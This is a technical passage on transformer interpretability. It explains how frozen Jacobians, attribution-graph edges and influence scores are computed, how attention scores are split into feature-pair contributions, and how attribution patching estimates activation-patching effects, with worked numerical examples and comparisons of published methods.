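In SwiGLU, Golden's treatment corresponds to freezing $u = \mathrm{Swish}(Wx)$ and leaving $Zx$ live. Someone could instead freeze $Zx$ and the sigmoid and leave $Wx$ live. In a model without biases, this would also reconstruct the output to within rounding error, but different tokens could come out as important for the same prompt. Golden's choice is natural because $Zx$ is the factor without an activation function, but nothing in the trained weights makes it the better choice.

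## Computing the full Jacobian between two positions

Attribution graphs detach the whole feed-forward output, so there is no need to choose a factor. With the attention weights and normalisation scales also held constant, each layer is a fixed linear map plus a constant. Multiplying the maps gives the Jacobian between any two positions, and a single backward pass computes every edge into a feature.

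### Multiplying the layers

Let $a^{\ell,h}_{ts}$ be the recorded attention weights and $r^{\ell}_s$ the recorded scale at position $s$ where the attention heads of layer $\ell$ read it. The frozen layer is

$$x^{\ell+1}_t = x^{\ell}_t + \sum_{s \le t}\sum_h \frac{a^{\ell,h}_{ts}}{r^{\ell}_s}\, W^{\ell,h}_{OV}\, x^{\ell}_s + c^{\ell}_t$$

where $c^{\ell}_t$ contains the detached feed-forward output and any biases. The constant has no derivative, so the layer's Jacobian from position $s$ to position $t$ is

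$$M^{(\ell)}_{ts} = \delta_{ts}\, I + \sum_h \frac{a^{\ell,h}_{ts}}{r^{\ell}_s}\, W^{\ell,h}_{OV}$$

with $\delta_{ts}$ equal to 1 if $s = t$ and 0 otherwise. (For LayerNorm, the centring matrix $P$ goes to the right of $W_{OV}$.) Arrange these blocks in a grid, with a row for each target position and a column for each source. The frozen Jacobian over several layers is one block of a matrix product:

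$$J^{\blacktriangledown}_{(\ell,s)\to(\ell',t)} = \Big[M^{(\ell'-1)} \cdots M^{(\ell+1)} M^{(\ell)}\Big]_{ts}$$

Vectors are columns here, so the earliest layer is on the right. Ameisen and colleagues write the source vector on the left, which makes their Jacobian the transpose of this one.

Multiplying out the product gives one term for each path through the model. At every layer, a path either follows the residual connection or goes through one attention head:

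$$J^{\blacktriangledown} = \sum_{p} \pi_n \cdots \pi_2\, \pi_1, \qquad \pi_k = I \ \text{ or } \ \frac{a_{ts}}{r_s}\, W_{OV}$$

The normalisation scale divides only what a head reads, so a residual step leaves the vector unchanged. Each head uses the scale at the position it reads from, not the position it writes to. The path formula in Ameisen et al. omits the scale, so anyone implementing it has to treat the scale as part of the OV matrix.

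Listing the paths is impossible in practice. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. To get from one position to the next, a path must move in exactly one layer through one of its heads, and in each of the other 11 layers it has 13 ways to stay where it is. That makes $12 \times 12 \times 13^{11}$, or about 260 trillion paths. The matrix product sums them without listing each one.

### A two-layer example

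This example uses a model with two positions, two layers and one head per layer. The residual stream is a single number and every scale is 1. The OV matrices are therefore also single numbers, 0.5 in the first layer and 2 in the second. Position 1 can attend only to itself. In the first layer, position 2 attends to position 1 with weight 0.6 and to itself with weight 0.4. In the second layer, both weights are 0.5.

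Four paths lead from position 1 to position 2:

| First layer | Second layer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Head copies from 1 to 2 | Residual connection at 2 | $0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$ |
| Head copies from 1 to 2 | Head at 2 reads position 2 | $0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$ |
| Residual connection at 1 | Head copies from 1 to 2 | $1 \times 1 = 1$ |
| Head at 1 reads position 1 | Head copies from 1 to 2 | $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ |

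The first-layer copy has strength $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, and both second-layer head steps have strength $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. The total is 2.1. Multiplying the layer matrices gives the same number in the bottom left corner:

$$M^{(2)}M^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.5 & 0 \\ 2.1 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the stream at position 1 had a scale of 2 when the second layer read it, the contributions of the last two paths would halve and the total would be 1.35. The contributions of the first two would stay the same, because those paths have already left position 1 by the second layer.

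This second version is the better test of a program because it can reveal that the matrices were multiplied in the wrong order. With all scales equal to 1, the wrong order also gives 2.1, because each row of attention weights sums to one and there are only two positions. With the scale of 2, the wrong order gives 1.2.

The 2.4 in the bottom right corner is the effect of position 2 on itself. Of this, 1 comes through the residual connections alone, and the other 1.4 passes through a head that attends to its own position. An attribution graph would show only the total. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that summing the paths discards useful information, since it can matter which head carried an influence if researchers already know what that head does.

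### The weight of an edge

An edge connects two vectors through this Jacobian. Suppose feature $i$ is at position $s$ in layer $\ell_i$, with activation $z_i$ and a decoder vector $d_i^{\ell}$ for each layer it writes to. Feature $j$ is at position $t$ in a later layer $\ell_j$, with encoder vector $e_j$. The edge weight is

$$E_{i\to j} = z_i \sum_{\ell=\ell_i}^{\ell_j - 1} e_j^{\top}\, J^{\blacktriangledown}_{(\ell+1,\,s)\to(\ell_j+1,\,t)}\; d_i^{\ell}$$

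A per-layer transcoder feature writes to only one layer, so the sum has a single term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* describes the resulting weight as the product of the source's decoder, the frozen Jacobian and the target's encoder.

It is easy to get the layer numbers wrong by one. A feature writes after the attention heads in its own layer have run, so the first heads that can move its output are in the next layer. The target reads after the heads in its own layer, so those heads can move the source's output too. *Circuit Insights* (2025) explicitly defines the Jacobian from the stream just after the source transcoder to the stream just before the target transcoder. The formula above can end at $\ell_j + 1$ because the derivative across the detached feed-forward layer in between is the identity.

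If the transcoder reads the normalised stream, $e_j$ must also be divided by the recorded scale at the target. Dunefsky and colleagues use a LayerNorm constant for the same purpose. They describe it as the vector's length before normalisation divided by its length after, but a multiplier has to be the reciprocal of that ratio.

In the two-layer example, suppose a feature at position 1 has an activation of 2. Its decoders are 0.5 before the first head and 0.2 between the two heads. A target at position 2 reads the stream after the second head with an encoder of 0.4. The first write passes through both layers, with a Jacobian of 2.1, and the second passes only through the second layer, with a Jacobian of 1. The edge weight is

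$$2 \times 0.4 \times (2.1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.2) = 1.0$$

Other kinds of edge use the same formula with different vectors at the ends. A token's embedding or an error vector replaces $z_i d_i$ at the source. If the target is a logit, the output matrix's vector for the logit's token replaces $e_j$.

### Why the edges add up, and where the biases go

A target's encoder takes a dot product with a sum of earlier outputs, so its preactivation $h_j$ is the sum of its incoming edges and a constant:

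$$h_j = \sum_i E_{i\to j} + b_j$$

where $i$ runs over the embeddings, the active features and the error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues print this sum with the weight per unit of activation in place of the full edge, but the source's activation has to be included for it to equal $h_j$.

Their equations also omit $b_j$, because they write the transcoder without biases. In a model with biases, $b_j$ combines the target's own encoder bias with whatever reaches the target from decoder biases, attention biases and the LayerNorm shift. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in text-to-image diffusion models, combines these constants into one number for each target and leaves it out of the graph.

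The bias term $b_j$ can be ignored when predicting changes, because it is constant. It matters when checking a program, since incoming edges that total 1.5 are consistent with a preactivation of 0.9 if $b_j$ is $-0.6$. It also matters for interpretation, because a feature with a strongly negative bias needs a lot of positive input to activate, and the graph does not show this.

### One backward pass for each target

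A backward pass starting from $e_j$ gives the row vector $e_j^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}$ for all earlier layers and positions at once, without computing the Jacobian itself. Below, `g[l, s]` is the resulting gradient at position `s` just after feed-forward layer `l`, with `l = 0` for the embeddings.

```text
run the model on the prompt and record its activations
compute the active features z and the error vectors err
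detach attention weights, scales and feed-forward outputs

for each target j (a logit or an active feature):
    set the gradient at j's layer and position to e_j
    run one backward pass to get g[l, s]
    for each token s:
        edge(token s -> j)   = g[0, s] · embedding[s]
    for each earlier layer l and position s:
        edge(error l,s -> j) = g[l, s] · err[l, s]
    for each active feature i in an earlier layer:
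        edge(i -> j) = z_i * sum over l of (g[l, s_i] · d_i[l])
```

The last sum covers the layers that feature `i` writes to before the target reads.

In the example, the gradient starts at 0.4 at position 2, after the second head. Going back through the second layer gives $0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$ at position 1 and $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ at position 2. Going back through the first layer gives $0.4 \times 1.5 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.84$ at position 1. The feature wrote 0.5 per unit of activation where the gradient is 0.84, and 0.2 where it is 0.4. Its edge is therefore $2 \times (0.42 + 0.08) = 1.0$, as before, and the same two gradients can be reused for any other feature at position 1.

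The number of backward passes grows in proportion to the number of active features, and Ameisen and colleagues report that these passes account for most of the computation. With 88 active features per token, as in the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, a 50-token prompt would need about 4,400 passes. With 235 per token, as in the Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary, it would need nearly 12,000. A longer prompt has more active features and makes each pass slower, so the total time grows faster than prompt length. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of active features and can reach millions even for a short prompt.

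An older way to build feature circuits was to set each active feature to zero and measure the effect on the model's performance. As *circuit-tracer* notes, this also takes one pass per feature, but the pass is forward instead of backward. Each forward pass yields a single number for the ablated feature, whereas a backward pass through the frozen model yields all the edges into its target.

Most features have little influence on the output, so Ameisen and colleagues sometimes compute only part of the graph. They begin with the logits and find their incoming edges. They then estimate which features most influence the logits, run backward passes from the top few, and update the estimates. They repeat these steps until they have explored a set number of nodes, treating features they haven't reached yet as error nodes.

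A diffusion model has features at every image patch as well as every word of the prompt, and running a backward pass for each feature was infeasible. *DifFRACT* therefore starts each circuit from one target feature, then repeatedly expands and prunes the circuit.

### The circuit-tracer library

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced *circuit-tracer* two months after the method's publication. The library follows the algorithm above and works with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with up to 2 billion in earlier open-source work on feature circuits.

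A user supplies a model, a set of transcoders and a single prompt. The library selects the most likely next tokens, stopping at ten or once they cover 95% of the probability, whichever comes first. It returns a matrix of direct effects among tokens, features, error nodes and logits. A user can also start from a function of the logits, such as the difference between two of them, to investigate why the model gave one answer a higher logit than another.

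Memory is a constraint because the transcoders are often much larger than the model. The library keeps the decoder vectors on disk and loads them onto the GPU only when needed, so its memory use stays close to that of the model alone. Gemma 2 2B fits on Google Colab's free GPU, which has 15 GB of memory, while larger models need up to 40 GB. A user can cap the number of features to trace from when a long prompt would make the matrix too large.

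By default, the library runs the model through the TransformerLens package, which supports the common model families. It can also use NNSight, which is slower but supports any language model on Hugging Face.

Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a website where they can run the library without writing code. They also described two independent implementations, one by EleutherAI and an internal one by the company Goodfire. A later Neuronpedia update (2026) lists support for Top-K transcoders, which keep only the $K$ largest preactivations at each position. The edges into such a feature still add up to its preactivation, but whether the feature stays active also depends on the preactivations of other features at that position, which those edges do not include.

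### From direct edges to total influence

An edge covers only the paths that avoid other features, but much of a feature's effect may travel through features in between. In a case that Hanna and Ameisen studied, Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because features for "accountant", which it has not yet written, activate other features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen changed the "accountant" features but held all the others fixed, the effect on the article was much weaker than when the others could respond.

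To rank nodes by their total influence, Ameisen and colleagues start from the same scaled absolute edge weights as in their completeness and replacement scores:

$$A_{ji} = \frac{|E_{i\to j}|}{\sum_k |E_{k\to j}|}$$

This $A$ is a matrix over the nodes of the graph and has nothing to do with attention weights. Its entries are the shares of direct influence. The entries of $A^2$ give the influence over routes of two steps, those of $A^3$ over three, and the sum over all lengths is

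$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forward through the model. The influence of node $i$ on the output is then $\sum_j p_j B_{ji}$, where $p_j$ is the token's probability if $j$ is a logit node and zero otherwise. In matrix form this is $B^{\top}p$. The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published computes $Bp$ instead. With its stated indexing, $Bp$ would be zero for every node because logits have no outgoing edges.

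Pruning uses these scores in two stages. The first keeps enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of the total influence. The second scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target node's influence, then keeps the edges that make up 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and about a five-hundredth as many edges, but it can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

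Researchers can get a sparse graph by pruning or by training a sparser transcoder. Lindsey and colleagues compared mixtures of the two on GPT-2 Small and found that neither extreme worked best. They suggest training transcoders with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

### Why an influence score is not a prediction

Taking absolute values makes opposing effects add up instead of cancelling. For example, a logit of 1 might have three incoming edges: $+3$ from feature Q, $-3$ from feature R and $+1$ from a token embedding. Suppose Q and R both receive all their input from a feature P, which has no direct edge to the logit, and there are no biases. The scaled edges into the logit are then $3/7$, $3/7$ and $1/7$, and P gets credit for the $6/7$ that passes through Q and R.

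| Node removed | Influence score | Change in the logit under the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.86 | 0 |
| Q | 0.43 | −3 |
| R | 0.43 | +3 |
| Token embedding | 0.14 | −1 |

The node with the highest score has no net effect on the logit. The lowest-scoring node accounts for all of the logit's value.

The score is a unitless share of influence, so it also doesn't indicate whether removing a node would raise or lower a logit, or by how much. Scaling the inputs discards the size of each node's activation, so a barely active feature passes on its share of influence in the same way as a strongly active one.

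A prediction from the linear model has to keep the signs and sizes. Let $V_{ji} = E_{i\to j}/z_i$ be the effect on node $j$ of one extra unit of activation in feature $i$. Raising feature $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ then changes logit $j$ by

$$\varepsilon\,\big[(I - V)^{-1}\big]_{ji}$$

as long as every feature that was active stays active and no new one switches on. In the example, this gives zero for P, because its two routes to the logit cancel.

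Ignoring signs is reasonable for choosing which nodes to display. A researcher would want to see P, Q and R, to explain why the model promotes and suppresses an answer at the same time. Ameisen and colleagues defend the scores by checking that they correlate with the measured effects of ablations.

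## Explaining the attention weights that were held fixed

An attribution graph does not explain why heads attended where they did, which on some prompts is what most needs explaining. Researchers can recover part of the explanation by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to.

### Two graphs that miss the important step

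Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues' graph runs straight from features on the first "Sally" to the output. It doesn't show why the model attended to that "Sally", which is that "Aunt" came before it and the model has just read "Aunt" again. Earlier methods could explain how even a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers performs this kind of induction, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as a regression from those methods.

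The second failure involves a multiple-choice question. Asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter "B" and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers later found three features that are active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They suspected that the features affect where later positions attend, but could not test this with the graph.

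### Splitting a score into pairs

An attention score is bilinear: it is linear in the query-side residual stream if the key side stays fixed, and linear in the key side if the query side stays fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this property to explain scores, and call the result QK attribution. They first write the residual stream at each position as a sum of feature vectors $d_i$ with activations $z_i$, a constant $b$ and an error $\epsilon$:

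$$x_t = \sum_i z_i^t\, d_i + b + \epsilon_t$$

Let $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, and hold the normalisation scales $r_t$ and $r_s$ at their recorded values. The score that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is then

$$\mathrm{score}_{ts} = \frac{x_t^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_s}{r_t\, r_s \sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{1}{r_t\, r_s \sqrt{d_k}}\Big[\sum_{i,j} z_i^t\, z_j^s\; d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } \epsilon\Big]$$

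Each term in the double sum belongs to one feature at $t$ and one at $s$, and the terms add up to the exact score on this prompt. Appending a 1 to each residual vector fits any biases in the query and key matrices into the same form, as Franco and Crovella (2024) show in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. In models that rotate queries and keys, $W_{QK}$ also depends on the distance between the positions, so part of the score reflects position instead of anything in the residual stream.

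The query's scale $r_t$ divides every score in the row, so a longer query-side vector shrinks the differences between scores and evens out the weights. The key's scale $r_s$ affects only one score in the row. Both scales are frozen, so if a feature changes attention mainly by lengthening either vector, no term in the sum shows it.

A term that pairs the query-side bias with a key-side feature means the head favours that feature whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 Small that attends to square brackets from any position, mainly because of such a bias.

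Ge and colleagues had already used the same expansion in 2024 to explain a case of induction. Their text contained "WebM" twice, and on the second "Web" an induction head attended to the first "M". The largest contributions to the head's attention score came from pairing a "Web" feature on the query side with features on the key side that activate on tokens following "Web". They traced these "preceding" features back to a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token. The Sally graph does not show which features led a head to attend to a particular token.

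### A worked example

Suppose a head at the second "Mary" in a text about Aunt Mary Sue attends to "Sue". The active features on the query side are "Mary", with activation 2, and "aunt's name", with activation 1. On the key side, "follows Mary" has activation 1 and "aunt's name" has activation 2. Each number in the first two columns below is an interaction strength multiplied by both activations, with the scales and $\sqrt{d_k}$ already divided out.

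| Query feature | Key: "follows Mary" | Key: "aunt's name" | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | $2 \times 1 \times 1.5 = 3.0$ | $2 \times 2 \times 0.05 = 0.2$ | 3.2 |
| "aunt's name" | $1 \times 1 \times (-0.1) = -0.1$ | $1 \times 2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ | 1.1 |
| Column total | 2.9 | 1.4 | 4.3 |

If the biases and errors interact only with each other and add 0.3, the score is 4.6. Each row or column total is a marginal contribution, which summarises how much one feature matters across all its partners. The row totals and the column totals each sum to the same 4.3, so adding a row total to a column total would count some pairs twice.

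A position's attention weight depends on its own score and on the scores of the other positions. Suppose there is only one position besides "Sue". Holding the scales fixed, we can remove key features from "Sue" and recompute the softmax twice, once with a low score at the other position and once with a high one.

| Key feature removed | Score of "Sue" | Weight if the competitor scores 0 | Weight if the competitor scores 4.6 |
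|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| "follows Mary" | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "aunt's name" | 3.2 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

The contributions to the score are the same in both cases, but removing "follows Mary" lowers the weight by 0.14 against the weak competitor and by 0.45 against the stronger one. The effects on the weight also aren't additive. Against the weak competitor, removing each feature separately lowers the weight by 0.14 and 0.03, while removing both lowers it by 0.42.

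QK attribution explains an attention score exactly, and a researcher can use that explanation alongside the graph. It does not restore the derivative that freezing the attention weights discards, so the graph's edges still predict no change in attention.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

A researcher using these attributions has to know which heads carried the influence along an edge, but an edge in the original graphs sums over far too many routes to list.

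Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by describing the residual stream at every layer with a sparse autoencoder and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. An edge can then pass through several heads in one layer, but never through a chain of heads. For a feature $i$ at position $s$ and a feature $j$ at position $t$ in the next layer, the contribution of head $h$, which they call its head loading, is

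$$L^{h}_{i \to j} = z_i\, z_j\; a^{h}_{ts}\; d_j^{\top}\, W^{h}_{OV}\, d_i$$

This formula uses the target's decoder vector where a transcoder graph would use its encoder, because Kamath and colleagues use the autoencoder's encoder only to find activations. The formula also leaves out the source's normalisation scale. That does not affect which heads rank highest on an edge, because all the heads in a layer read the same normalised vector.

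Without transcoders, the edges that pass through feed-forward layers are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues accepted this drawback after trying two methods that keep the transcoders or use a similar replacement for attention. In both, reconstruction errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

In their interface, a user selects an edge between two positions, sees which heads carried it, and opens a list of query-key pairs for one of those heads. The list puts the largest terms first and shows each feature's description.

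### What the case studies found

For the Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried the name from the first "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their scores were higher for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. A separate set of heads had earlier copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". In these heads, the main feature pairs combined "first name" features on the query side with "title preceding a name" features on the key side, which respond to words such as "Aunt" and "Mr."

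Kamath and colleagues tested the first part by scaling the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where the chosen heads computed their scores. When they suppressed these features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is stronger evidence than intervening on the whole residual stream would give, because what the heads copied from "Sally" stayed the same.

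However, they needed to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads start attending to "Sally" when the first ones stop.

A version of the prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue" showed two independent interactions, like those in the worked example. "Mary" features on the query side interacted with "token after Mary" features, and "name of aunt or uncle" features interacted with each other. The cross terms were weak, so a single matching rule could not explain both interactions.

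For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the correct option partly because of a query-side bias towards "correct answer" features. Features for the multiple-choice context strengthened this preference. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B's tokens and, in some runs, adding them to the tokens of A or C. They report that the experiments validated the mechanism. They could trace the "correct answer" features to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid how information from other tokens contributed.

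In another example, the copied information alone could not explain why the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, and the differences between the graphs don't explain why the yellow prompt activates "plausible properties" and the red one "discordant statements". Different heads carry the edges for each prompt. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance heads" do so when they don't.

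The researchers then replaced "yellow" with "red" on the query side of these heads by suppressing one feature and adding another. Attention moved from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. In the arithmetic case, the query side had a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5, and the researchers found no clear sign that the model had first calculated the correct sum.

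In French, the model completes "Le contraire de 'petit' est" (the opposite of "small" is) with "grand". Ameisen and colleagues' graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but did not explain the reversal. A limited set of heads carried these edges, and their attention scores depended partly on "opposite" features on the query side. Suppressing those features made the model predict synonyms of "small" instead.

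Unlike Ameisen and colleagues' interventions, these interventions let the attention weights change, so they provide causal evidence for particular pairs of features. But they cover only a few chosen prompts in one model, and Kamath and colleagues do not estimate how often the largest pairs in a list would pass this test.

### Too many pairs, heads and competitors

The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of active features. If each position had 88 active features, a single head would have 7,744 feature pairs for every pair of positions. A 50-token prompt has 1,275 pairs of positions, so one head would have about 9.9 million feature pairs. Head loadings reduce the number a researcher has to inspect, but an individual score may still depend on many small terms. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that some attention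 may depend on the balance of positive and negative interactions, which is hard to express as a simple rule. It also warns that the features a head copies may not be the ones that determine its scores, so the edges of an attribution graph don't reliably show which pairs matter.

Splitting an attention score into different units can shorten the list of terms needed to explain it. Franco and Crovella applied a singular value decomposition to each head's $W_{QK}$, with its biases included. In GPT-2 Small, this gives at most 64 terms, each of which pairs one query-side direction with one key-side direction. They found that 20 or fewer terms usually accounted for the score, and often just two or three did.

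That count depends on how they separate signal from noise. They discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, so every term they keep is positive. If the terms were 5, 2, −1 and −1, the rule would keep only the 5 and drop the other three, which sum to zero. This is useful for finding what attracted a head's attention, but it hides inhibition.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space of query-key interactions into low-rank parts to find directions with a clearer meaning. It then attributes attention scores to these parts, some of which represent semantic categories.

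A second difficulty is that several heads may share one behaviour, which researchers call attention superposition. Explaining one head's score then explains only a fraction of the behaviour. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues used multi-token transcoders to test for this in an 18-layer model. The transcoders' features move between positions using a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error.

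They also found signs that the sharing extends across layers. A sparse autoencoder trained jointly on the value vectors of two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. Jermyn and colleagues present these results as preliminary, but they fit the Sally experiment, where the researchers had to intervene on many heads at once.

Competition in the softmax is harder to summarise. Even a large term has no effect on the weights if it adds the same amount to every position's score. A head may also attend to one position because something lowered the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions, including negative ones, for those other positions, but have no automatic way to find the important ones.

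### Replacing or simplifying the attention layers

Several groups have tried to extend the transcoder approach from feed-forward layers to attention. Multi-token transcoders show what information moves and between which positions, but they reuse the original heads' attention patterns and so cannot explain those patterns.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to explain the patterns by training matched query and key features, in which each query feature interacts only with its own partner. This would avoid the quadratic growth, since 1,000 features on each side would have 1,000 interactions instead of a million. But the version with one direction per feature did not reproduce the attention patterns well unless many features were active. Nearly all of the contribution came from around a thousand induction features, however many others the researchers added. Some were quite specific, such as one for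 induction on surnames.

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, learns a new set of heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train it to replace an attention layer with many small units, each of which copies a single number:

$$z^{h}_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^{h}_{ts}\, (w^{h}_V)^{\top} x_s$$

Each unit $h$ has an attention pattern $A^h$ and a value vector $w_V^h$, so a researcher can jointly examine where it attends and what it copies. He et al. found cleaner and more specific versions of known heads, including induction heads.

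In an appendix to the paper's 2025 version, they replaced both kinds of layer in a two-layer transformer, using transcoders for the feed-forward layers. This gave a clear graph of induction when combined with QK attribution, but the model was too limited to reveal more interesting behaviour. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applied the same combination to the chess model LC0 and used rules to check that the features matched concepts from chess theory.

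According to OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, a software package from a team at Fudan University, these "complete replacement models" were introduced for language models in February 2026. Users can now make such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on the site described in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. Each Lorsa unit is a node, and selecting one shows a list of the features and feature pairs that contribute most to its attention score. These lists are still necessary because a Lorsa unit computes its own attention pattern, which a linear graph has to hold constant just as it does the original pattern.

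Another option is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 further to make its attention patterns sparse, then compares cross-layer transcoder graphs for the original and modified models. To account for 90% of the attention contribution to an edge, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. In one example, it needed five heads where the original needed more than forty. However, the simpler graph describes the retrained model, and the original may compute the same answer differently.

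### Following paths through queries and keys

A researcher can also continue tracing backwards from the scores to whatever produced them. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) do this in *Every Component is a Lookup* with a method called UNPACK, which needs one forward pass and no transcoders. UNPACK starts with each component's direct contribution to a logit. At an attention head, it divides the credit among source positions and then among the earlier components that contributed to the head's keys, queries or values. It continues until all the credit reaches the input tokens or becomes too small to follow.

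They tested the method on 100 prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is the recipient, Alice. The table shows how often the recipient received the most credit in GPT-2 Small, using the version of the method that also accounts for how well each source's value matches the head's output.

| Paths followed | More credit than the first "Bob" | Most credit of any token | Most credit, ignoring the start-of-text marker |
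|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 78% | 21% | 58% |
| Keys, queries and values | 99% | 97% | 98% |

Following all three paths works much better than following keys alone. But an ordinary attribution graph already follows values, and Chen and colleagues did not test a version that follows only values, so their comparison does not show how much keys and queries add to the graph. They also gave each path a third of the credit by convention, without measuring each path's share in the model.

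The method did distinguish two mentions of the same name. When Chen and colleagues traced the logit for "Bob" instead of "Alice", the first "Bob" received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second only 7.3%. In control prompts with three different names, the name in the same position as the second "Bob" received 23.9% for its own logit. This fits the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped for the task in GPT-2 Small in 2023, in which repeating a name causes the model to suppress it. The gap between the two mentions also appeared in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

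Starting from a head instead of a logit shows which earlier heads that head depends on. For induction heads, the method found previous-token heads among the contributors to the keys on 98% of attempts, with a median rank of 3. For the heads that copy the recipient's name, it found the suppressing heads among the contributors to the queries every time, with a median rank of 1. A head counted as found if it was among the top 100 components, which is lenient in a model with 144 heads, so the median ranks are stronger evidence than the success rates.

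Chen and colleagues obtained these rankings by looking only at the path that Wang and colleagues had identified. Ranking components by total credit instead can give feed-forward layers and early heads high scores just because many paths pass through them. If a behaviour's circuit were unknown, researchers would have to choose which of the three paths to examine without an earlier finding to guide them.

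## Frozen gradients compared with ordinary gradients

The ordinary gradient correctly estimates the effect of a small enough change, while a frozen gradient generally does not. Researchers often make larger changes, such as replacing an activation with its value on another prompt, and either gradient may then be closer to the measured effect. Freezing normalisation scales and activation gates together has improved estimates for these larger changes in several models. There is less evidence that freezing attention weights helps, and doing so sets the estimated effect of every query and key to zero.

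### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Activation patching tests which activations carry the difference between two prompts. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, illustrates it with GPT-2 Small and the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", whose answer is "Mary". In a second prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". A researcher runs the model on prompt A, replaces a single activation $n$ with its value from prompt B, and lets all the later layers recompute. The effect is the change in a score $L$, such as the difference between the two names' logits:

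$$\text{effect}(n) = L(A \mid n \leftarrow n_B) - L(A)$$

Each activation requires its own run, so testing all 1,200 attention heads in GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by its gradient:

$$\text{estimate}(n) = (n_B - n_A)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{A}$$

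One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass on prompt A gives the gradients. Together they take about as much compute as four forward passes, which is a 30,000-fold reduction in the GPT-2 XL example. To test a stop-gradient, a researcher can put the frozen gradient into the same formula and check whether the estimates move closer to the measured effects.

Nanda found that estimates from ordinary gradients worked well for attention heads and most layer outputs in GPT-2 Small, but poorly for whole residual streams and the first feed-forward layer. That layer appears to act as an extension of the token embedding. Since there is no meaningful halfway point between the tokens "John" and "Mary", a linear approximation is unlikely to work well there.

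### Normalisation and large patches

Gradient estimates of patches to the residual stream near the last layer are less accurate than Nanda expected. He thought they would be almost exact, because little follows except the final normalisation and a fixed matrix. To see why they are not, suppose the stream has two entries and is $(1, 0)$ on prompt A and $(0, 1)$ on prompt B, normalisation divides by the vector's length, and the score is the second entry minus the first. Patching B's stream into A raises the score by 2, from −1 to +1.

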